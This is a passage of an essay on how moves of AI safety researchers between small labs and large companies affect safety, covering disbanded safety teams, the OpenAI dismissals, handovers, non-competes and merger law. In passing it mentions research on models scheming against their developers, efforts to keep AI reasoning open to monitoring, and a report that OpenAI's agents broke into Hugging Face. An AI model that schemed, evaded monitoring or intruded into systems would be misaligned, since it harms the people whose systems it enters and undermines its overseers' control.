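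It is less certain how far this applies to Ruth. The study could trace knowledge because firms had disclosed their inventions in public patents, but a company can keep a safety method secret for years. The semiconductor result also shows where knowledge went without measuring what the previous employer lost. A region gains most when people circulate, so that a firm that loses one engineer can hire another, but small AI labs, apart from some start-ups, get few people back.

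Safety staff move between the large companies. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and said he would continue the Superalignment mission there, including research on weak models supervising strong ones. In 2026 Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, which tries to make models follow their developers' intentions, and she now reports to Leike. Moves from Anthropic to OpenAI are rarer but do happen. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for anticipating severe risks from its models.

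These three probably brought their judgement with them. Vallone knows which answers to distressed users sounded kind but did harm, and Anthropic did not have to repeat her work to learn that. But it's hard to say how much depended on their moving. OpenAI had already published the experiment with GPT-4, so Anthropic's staff could read about it without hiring Leike. He could add knowledge of the versions that failed, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much he was free to share. OpenAI, meanwhile, had to continue without him.

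### Less criticism from outside

Researchers who move to industry write about 65 percent fewer papers, but that figure covers all AI research, and the drop is probably smaller in safety research. Companies publish a good deal of safety research, partly because it helps their reputation and partly because a paper on detecting deception helps rivals less than one on cheaper training. But they can choose which results to release. A university group that finds an embarrassing flaw in a company's model has good reason to publish it, while an employee who finds the same flaw needs the company's permission.

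The pressure can be mild. Carlsmith wrote that although he was speaking only for himself, he had shared his farewell post with the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. That is ordinary courtesy, and there is no sign that either employer asked for changes. Still, an independent critic of Anthropic would not routinely have shown the company a draft.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, though he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

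Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers. Within days the company dropped the terms and told former employees that it released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

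These terms are gone, so they are weak evidence of what a researcher would sign today. But they show how an offer of shares can give a researcher a reason to stay silent, since much of their wealth may depend on the company's goodwill or its stock price. Ordinary confidentiality rules also still apply, so Ruth could not tell her old colleagues about a dangerous behaviour in her new employer's unreleased model without the company's permission.

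A good reply is that insiders make better-informed critics. Nobody at a nonprofit could have known that the Superalignment team was short of chips. When Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to new products, people listened because he had been there. If safety-minded researchers all stayed outside, the public would hear more criticism, but it would be less informed. However, employees who hope to change a company from within have a strong reason to delay public criticism, and Leike made his only once he was leaving.

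### Safety teams that did not last

A researcher who joins a large company's safety team might find a year later that the team no longer exists. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after about ten months, when the team's two leaders had left. The company said it was spreading the team's members through its research so that safety would be part of more projects. It put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. About six months later he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines, so in this case a start-up gained a researcher from a larger company.

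OpenAI set up another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it too. The six or seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. That is fairly plausible for Mission Alignment, since the team was small and did more explaining than technical research. The end of Superalignment is harder to describe as routine, because it came less than a year after OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of its computing power for four years.

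Safety staff can still be effective when a company spreads them across its teams. An engineer who labels preference data can do as much for safety as a specialist in a separate department. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can object if the company cuts that budget. Once the team's members have joined other projects, outsiders can no longer see whether they still spend their time on safety.

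How much a researcher's move helps safety depends heavily on how long her new team lasts. Suppose Ruth would do three times as much useful safety work per month at the company as at her lab, a multiplier invented for illustration. If her new team closed after ten months and she then moved to ordinary product work, she would do the equivalent of 30 months of her old work in her first three years, compared with 36 if she had stayed. The team would have to last a year for her to match what she would have done at the lab. If she instead moved straight to another safety team, as Leike did, she would do far more than at the lab.

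*OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July 2026, while the company was preparing to list on the stock market. Several former OpenAI employees had already gone to Anthropic. These departures don't show that safety staff leave unusually often, because that would require knowing how many stayed and how often other staff leave. Companies growing this fast can be expected to lose a few well-known people regularly.

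Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, also resigned that February and published a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at the company. Some headlines called him Anthropic's head of safety. The company thanked him but pointed out that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The correction matters because losing a research team leader disrupts a company much less than losing the person who decides which models it may release.

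Sharma's letter is also better evidence of a safety gain than most coverage suggested. He said he was proud of having helped to develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use. He could hardly have put defences into a company's product from a university. He talked of studying poetry next, so his knowledge did not go to a rival or back to a small lab.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

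In the best-documented recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. Korbak and Balesni had come from outside organisations that test companies' models. Balesni had worked at Apollo Research, where he co-wrote its 2024 paper on whether OpenAI's o1 and other models would scheme against their developers. Korbak had worked at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In 2025, while still at those organisations, the two were lead authors on a paper warning that developers could lose the chance to check AI systems' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

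Balesni and Korbak both carried on with this cause at OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Until the dismissals, this was close to an ideal example of how such moves can improve safety, because two people who understood outside testing were helping outside testers from inside the company.

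OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

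OpenAI may have had good evidence for the dismissals but been unable to publish it, and a company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about sensitive information. But an employee's contact with an outside evaluator is useful only if the two can talk candidly. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. If she is right, the dismissals affected many more people than the three who lost their jobs. It is too early to tell, and she had reason to see the matter in the worst light.

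Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the episode as an excuse to pull back from METR. The company signed its new agreement with METR the following month, so it has not pulled back, at least formally.

### Whether the company keeps what it hires

Some of the knowledge a small lab loses may disappear at the hiring company, in which case nobody gains. John Langford's account of his research group at Microsoft is relevant because that group ended up under the same leadership as the former Ai2 staff.

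Langford joined Microsoft in 2012 and is known for his work on machine-learning systems that choose what to show a user and learn from the response. After ChatGPT appeared, he and several colleagues set up AI Frontiers within Microsoft Research because they thought individual researchers with promising ideas needed more structure to compete with larger, richer teams. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* dates the group's founding to October 2023. The group produced the Phi family of small language models and AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents. It also did research on safety and on attacking agents to find their weaknesses.

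In September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman runs. Langford left and declared the group over. In a November blog post, which Mint's *Who is John Langford?* draws on, he wrote that the philosophy of the division's "ex-Inflection leadership" was "scaling, and aggressively not research". He granted that building larger models makes sense for a company like Microsoft because the returns are more predictable. He also saw plenty of evidence that the division did not really want his group. An anonymous commenter who had moved to the division from another team agreed.

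Microsoft had not publicly answered Langford's criticism when Mint wrote about him. In announcing the move, before he criticized it, Microsoft Research had described it very differently, calling Microsoft AI a natural fit and saying the group would keep pursuing the same goal there. Other members may be happy in their new division. Langford was also one of several leaders. Microsoft Research listed Ece Kamar as the group's managing director in January 2024, so his departure need not have ended its work.

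If his account is broadly right, Microsoft kept what it acquired from Inflection in 2024, and the people it hired went on to set the direction of a whole division, but an older group of Microsoft's own researchers lost its purpose. A hiring company may therefore keep the newcomers' knowledge and lose that of its existing researchers. A study that followed only the newcomers would miss this loss.

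The former Ai2 researchers are in a better position than Langford's group was. Suleyman's team chose to recruit them, whereas a reorganisation sent AI Frontiers to managers who, by Langford's account, had not asked for it. Post-training is also useful to a division that wants stronger models soon. Microsoft AI has less use for some of the researchers' other knowledge, such as how to prepare training data and checkpoints so that outsiders can study them. That knowledge is most at risk, and the work that depends on it could stop even if nobody forbids it.

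Microsoft had broken up a group with safety-relevant knowledge before Suleyman arrived. Its ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI and looked for risks in products that used OpenAI's models. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The Verge's *Microsoft lays off team that taught employees how to make AI tools* reports that a vice-president told staff the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team was evolving, with more of its effort going into individual products. Microsoft laid off the remaining members a few months later.

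The company replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and was spending more on responsibility overall. Both claims may be true, but one former employee recalled that product staff would read the Office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team's job, the employee said, had been to show them how, and a written policy does not preserve that kind of knowledge.

### Four kinds of move

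The effect on safety depends mostly on what the researcher did before the move and what she does after it. The conclusions below apply to moves from a small organisation to a large company, although much of the evidence about working inside large companies comes from people who moved between them.

| Move | Likely effect on safety | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher to a safety team | Gain, if the team lasts | Moderate |
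| Safety researcher to product work | Loss, unless the work concerns harmful behaviour | Weak |
| Builder of open models to a closed lab | Loss for outside research, unknown gain inside | Moderate for the loss, very weak for the gain |
| Independent evaluator to a company it tested | Small loss | Weak |

A safety researcher who joins a safety team at a large company can study stronger models and use what she learned elsewhere, and her work can end up in a real product, as Sharma's defences did. But the case that such moves help safety is not strong, because some of these teams have been short-lived and her departure hurts the group she leaves. A company that hires the only senior person in a group of six could well do more harm than good, even if she does excellent work afterwards.

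Conclusions about safety researchers who move into product work rest mainly on reasoning, and no study seems to have counted how many make this move. A researcher who stops looking for harmful behaviour and starts making a model faster uses her safety knowledge only when a safety question happens to come up. Job titles are also a poor guide, because Vallone's research on distressed users was in a sense product work but was plainly about safety. It would be more informative to ask which releases a researcher could still stop.

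The loss from hiring away builders of open models is the best supported of the four, because outside safety researchers already rely on Olmo and have few alternatives. The loss is partial, since the old models remain available and Ai2 is training another. The only possible offsetting gain is that these researchers may be making Microsoft's models safer. Microsoft could easily provide better evidence of that by publishing what the researchers learn about harmful behaviour in post-training, even if it kept the models closed.

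The gains and losses to safety are most evenly balanced for independent evaluators. An evaluator who joins a company knows what outside testers need and can help them get it, as Korbak apparently did for METR. But she can no longer compare several companies' models from a neutral position, and the company can dismiss her. The table shows a small loss partly because outside evaluators can now get more access. When they had to work at a company to see inside it, moving could be worth the loss of independence. Now an evaluator with a METR contract and an Anthropic laptop already has much of the access that moving would bring, so she would lose more than she gained.

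## How a small lab can keep what its people know

An evaluator may turn down a company's offer because she values her independence, but a lab can't rely on that. It can prepare for departures by spreading what its people know among colleagues, give them reasons to stay, or use the law to hold them back. Preparing is the cheapest of these and restricts nobody, although the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Economists have studied legal restrictions much more thoroughly, and many of their findings count against using them.

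### Logs, reasons and failures

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, with its development notes and a daily logbook of the training. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the release was meant to help other researchers build on the work. The 114-page logbook records the work of the engineers who took turns on call for two months to keep roughly 1,000 chips running. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the published figures that training ran for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. Much of what the team learned must therefore have been about breakdowns, which a research paper usually covers in a paragraph.

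Keeping a log of that kind takes little effort. It comes to about two pages a day, and an engineer can write much of it while waiting for a job to restart. The benefit is harder to establish. In *OPT-175B large language model applications*, Meta said it hoped the logbook would help newcomers to the field, but nobody seems to have tested whether a team that has such a log trains its next model any faster. Notes on repairs to 2021 hardware are also of little use now, so the logbook is more valuable as an example of record-keeping than as a manual.

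A log may show that somebody lowered the learning rate at three in the morning, but not why. To record their reasons, software developers often use a decision record, a short note in a format that Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. It describes the situation, the decision and the consequences. In a note on her malware filter, Ruth could state what the tester saw, the filter's drawbacks, and which test a successor should run before removing it. Writing it would take her ten minutes. People skip such notes because the benefit goes to somebody else a year later, so a lab might refuse changes to its main training code until the note is written.

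Failed experiments deserve their own list, because a folder of several thousand runs doesn't show which failures were informative. Each entry could give the size of the test, the number of attempts, and whether the idea itself seemed wrong or only the way the team tried it. The last item is important because a careless entry can do harm. A note reading "doesn't work" after the first attempt would have discouraged successors from trying one of the better techniques in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. But a list that prevented one wasted week on a cluster like the one that trained Olmo 3 would save about $340,000.

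### A second person, on a different team

Written records don't help much with skills, so someone besides the people who already do a critical task has to learn it by doing it. That person should work on another team, because one person elsewhere in the lab is enough to preserve the knowledge if a company hires most of the team that had it.

Suppose Ruth's lab has ten tasks that each have only one person who can do them, and a second person spends half a day a week on each task. That takes the equivalent of one full-time job, or less than 2 percent of a staff of sixty. The specialists also lose some of their time to teaching. A lab of six people would find that time much harder to spare, and it may have no other team.

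Mississippi's ambulance firms lost about twice as much knowledge through turnover as through fading skills, so cross-training could prevent a lot of loss. David and Brachet did not test cross-training, however, and a second person who has only watched a task may not have learned it. The lab can easily check by having her do the task alone while the first person is on holiday.

Publishing everything has a similar effect, because staff have to explain their work to strangers, who soon find the gaps. The record also survives if the lab closes. At Ai2, the public files were good enough for Google's engineers to recreate a training run. But publishing helps recruiters identify good researchers, and a start-up that sells access to its model may lose its business if it gives the model away. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also train away its refusals. A lab worried about this could publish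 its training logs and the reasons for its decisions without releasing the weights.

### Ruth's last four weeks

Suppose Ruth accepts the offer and gives four weeks' notice. The plan below is an illustration, as no study seems to have compared ways of handing over an AI research post. Four weeks is optimistic, since most American employees can leave without notice, and some employers cut off access the day someone resigns to join a competitor.

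For that reason she spends the first two days passing on knowledge that only she has and whose loss could hurt people outside the lab. She starts with her unresolved suspicions, for example that the current model gives dangerous advice to users who claim to be nurses. She assigns each suspicion to a named colleague, with a date for testing it. Next she records which safeguards nobody should remove without a test, and which models the lab held back and why. She and her replacement also call the outside testers and security teams who know only her at the lab.

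She spends the rest of the first week on whatever could stop the lab from working, such as accounts in her name and how to recover a failed training run. After that, she writes down the reasons for her data rules, including why the team threw out that batch of web text.

In the second week Ruth works beside her deputy and a data engineer from a different team. The deputy will learn fastest but may well follow her to the company, so the data engineer learns the work too. The two of them do the work while Ruth watches. One week may not be enough, as the Glasgow physicists found in their work on sapphire.

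In the third week, she stays out of the way while her colleagues take a small model through the whole process, including the safety checks. Somebody plants a fault for them to find. They write down every question they want to ask her, and she answers in writing at the end of each day, so she doesn't have to guess what they will need to know.

She leaves discussion of failed experiments and ideas for the next model until the last week, because losing that knowledge would be unfortunate but not dangerous. She and the lab also agree that she will spend a few hours answering questions over the following months, if her new employer consents in writing. Microsoft accepted a similar arrangement for Inflection, though a nonprofit without a licence deal has less to bargain with.

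If five people resign together, they will all need the same colleagues' attention at once, and the plan will fail after the first week. A lab would be wise to have every project leader complete the first week's list twice a year, when nobody is leaving.

### Money, machines and reasons to stay

No small lab can match an offer of $62.5 million a year, but most offers are much lower. Academics who moved to industry ended up earning about 63 percent more than those who changed universities. Matching that for someone on $150,000 would cost another $94,500 a year, or just under $1 million a year for ten people. That is a lot of money for a university group but feasible for a lab with a grant the size of Ai2's. However, the company can raise its offer, and colleagues who got no increase may start looking for other jobs. A bonus paid when a training run ends costs less and is probably better value,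 because it delays a departure until the lab can cope with it.

Researchers also leave because they fear their work will stop, and longer funding addresses that fear. It also leaves funders less free to change course. The Ai2 case only weakly supports longer funding. Uncertainty about a funder helped push researchers out, but the five-year OMAI grant did not keep Hanna Hajishirzi, one of its investigators.

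Joint appointments let a professor keep teaching her students, and they cost the university little if the company pays for her other days. They don't help a nonprofit like Ai2 when the two employers are a university and Microsoft. They are also a poor fit for evaluators, because someone who works two days a week for a company can't judge its models independently.

If researchers accept about 20 percent less pay for a job that lets them publish, someone earning $200,000 at an open lab should be about as happy there as in a secretive job at $250,000. The secretive job pays 25 percent more, so the freedom to publish would offset less than half of the typical 63 percent raise.

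### The case against bidding for stars

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* that universities and mission-driven labs shouldn't compete on salary, even if they find a billionaire to pay for it. They think the competition rests on a myth of the lone genius. The most cited scientists tend to do their highest-impact work in papers with many authors, and Nobel laureates' teams of co-authors have grown steadily. In their view, a good institution makes its members more productive and outlasts any of them. It also spreads power, because committees allocate resources and peer reviewers decide what enters the scientific record.

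The first of three proposals is to build AI for the public, as two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre did with Apertus, a language model whose weights, data and development process are all open. Its makers wanted a model that industry and public administration could trust, and that respected data licences and handled local languages. They did not try to match the leading companies. The second proposal is to raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs while limiting the growth of pay for prominent professors. The third is to offer rewards that companies can't, including promotion for academics who advise governments or maintain public software, and protection from political and corporate interference.

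The pay proposal has merit because it directs money to postdocs, and researchers under 40 leave universities far more often than older ones. It could still backfire if senior researchers, who now seldom leave, started leaving once their pay stopped growing.

The evidence about teams is less convincing, because a paper with fifty authors may still have depended on one person who chose the problem. Institutions also do not always withstand the loss of their members as well as Sanders and Schneier suggest. The German science departments that the Nazis purged had long traditions and many committees, but those that lost scientists were still behind decades later. The loss of a single scientist fits Sanders and Schneier's view better, since it did only moderate harm to collaborators.

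A more serious objection is that none of this will keep a researcher who needs as much computing as the largest companies use for their best models. A better civic mission would hardly have kept Ali Farhadi at Ai2, for example, because he wanted to work on the largest models. Public computing narrows the gap without closing it. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Olmo 3, so a public machine can support serious work. But governments would have to spend many billions to keep up with the companies.

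Sanders and Schneier could reply that a public lab should let such people go and choose questions it can answer with the resources it has. That is often good advice for safety research. Xiao and Aranguri traced the fault in OLMo 2 without training a model from scratch, and METR studies the most capable models without training any. The advice is much worse for a lab whose purpose is to give outsiders an open model nearly as good as the best closed ones.

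### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after she leaves. California doesn't enforce these clauses against employees, so a lab there can't use one to stop Ruth. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so the rules elsewhere in the country still depend on the state. British courts enforce reasonable clauses. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes and long notice periods to keep some staff in Britain away from rivals for up to a year while paying them in full.

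The best evidence on the effect of non-compete clauses comes from Michigan, which ended its ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compares the state's inventors with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Michigan's inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for people with narrow specialities and for people with skills tied to one firm, and Ruth would belong to both groups.

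So non-competes keep people, but they also drive some of the best ones further away. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found in *Regional Disadvantage?* that enforcement pushed inventors out of Michigan to states that didn't enforce non-competes, especially inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more impact. If a Seattle lab relied on non-competes, its researchers could prefer San Francisco from the start.

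Non-compete clauses can also harm AI safety by keeping researchers out of the field. Marx interviewed speech recognition inventors for *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011) and found that some had left their field for a time to avoid a lawsuit. If a safety researcher did this, her old lab would still lose her, and no other lab could use what she knows. AI labs catch up with their rivals within months, so a year away would leave much of her knowledge out of date. Small labs would also suffer if large companies used these clauses widely, because many of their founders, such as Mira Murati and Beth Barnes, came from those companies.

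Paid leave is fairer than an unpaid ban, but no small lab could afford to pay many people a year's salary for doing no work. An agreed notice period of a month or two, long enough for a proper handover, would provide most of the benefit while restricting the researcher far less.

### Suing over secrets

Even in California, an employer can sue over confidential files that a departing employee takes. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary and two former Apple employees, accusing them of extracting product secrets through recruitment. Apple claims that OpenAI asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring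 hundreds of Apple's staff is legal in California, but using confidential documents that they took with them would be a problem.

The suit got Apple some protection within about three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* describes a hearing on 14 October at which the judge said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction. OpenAI agreed at the hearing not to use the disputed material for now and to collect copies of the contents of 14 employees' devices. Six weeks later, OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets. According to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), the trial will begin on 19 July 2027, and neither side has yet proved its allegations of theft.

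That dispute is about consumer devices. NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Engineer For Allegedly Taking Secrets To OpenAI* describes a case closer to AI labs, in which xAI alleged that an engineer took confidential material about its Grok chatbot after accepting a job at OpenAI. Both plaintiffs are rich, whereas a university group could hardly pay for a year of litigation, and an open lab has already published most of what it might sue over. More fundamentally, a court order that stops a company from using a file would not give Ruth's old lab her judgement back.

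One of the disputed clauses bars former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year, which bears directly on group hires. OpenAI is challenging it as too broad. Under a narrow version, Ruth could still leave and her colleagues could still apply, but she couldn't tell the recruiter whom to bring. That might turn a group hire into a series of separate departures, which a lab survives much better. But the hiring company's recruiters can find the names on the lab's papers, and California's courts have become reluctant to enforce even these clauses.

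Secrecy rules can also discourage people from speaking about risks, as Jasmine Wang feared would happen at OpenAI after the dismissals there. US federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That protection may not cover dangerous model behaviour, which may be legal, or reports to METR, which is not a government office. Since January 2026 California has also protected certain safety staff at the largest developers when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A small lab can go further at almost no cost by stating in its contracts that confidentiality never prevents present or former staff from taking a safety concern to a regulator or a named outside evaluator.

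### What competition authorities can do

Licence-and-hire deals escape automatic review in the United States, but they can still be challenged. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) says that the authorities may investigate deals that nobody had to report. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine such deals to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the FTC and the Justice Department not to let companies escape the usual checks.

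The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion, and Groq's chief executive and several colleagues moved to Nvidia. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* cites two people with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the department had reached no conclusion and might find nothing wrong. They said it might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. A fine would not send anyone back to Groq, though it might persuade other companies to make ordinary acquisitions, which regulators can review. But those also move the team to the buyer.

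Two former Groq engineers are challenging the same deal on different grounds. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* describes the suit they filed on 2 October 2026. They claim that Groq's board arranged the deal without a shareholder vote and cancelled ordinary employees' stock options while insiders got their benefits early. If the engineers win, future deals may leave more money for employees who stay. That would make the deals fairer and might help a start-up keep its remaining staff after its leaders go.

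European authorities considered Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team a merger but did not block it. Britain's regulator reviewed the deal and cleared it. The European Commission also thought it amounted to a merger, but The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reports that the Commission took no decision because all seven countries that had requested a review withdrew their requests. They withdrew after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a country can't refer a small deal to the Commission if it has no power to review the deal itself. The Dutch authority, ACM, gave the ruling as its reason for withdrawing. Germany's Bundeskartellamt (2024) called the deal a de facto takeover that fell under merger control, but Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority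 to take it further.

New EU merger guidelines may change how the Commission judges the deals that do reach it. Mondaq's *A Guide To The Proposed Changes To EU Merger Rules* notes that the draft explicitly includes effects on workers but keeps the basic legal test. The draft's "innovation shield" would also make some purchases of small innovative companies easier to approve. Neither change would give the Netherlands the power it lacked in the Inflection case. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines* expects the final version in late 2026 or early 2027.

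Even a regulator that enforced merger law vigorously would do little for most small labs. Universities and nonprofits rarely sign licence-and-hire deals, and nobody has reported one between Microsoft and Ai2. The British regulator's reasoning about Inflection might apply to Microsoft hiring from Ai2, but merger law is mainly about competition in a market, and Ai2 gives its models away. It is also unclear what a regulator could order, since forbidding Microsoft to employ ten particular researchers would impose a non-compete on people who had never signed one.
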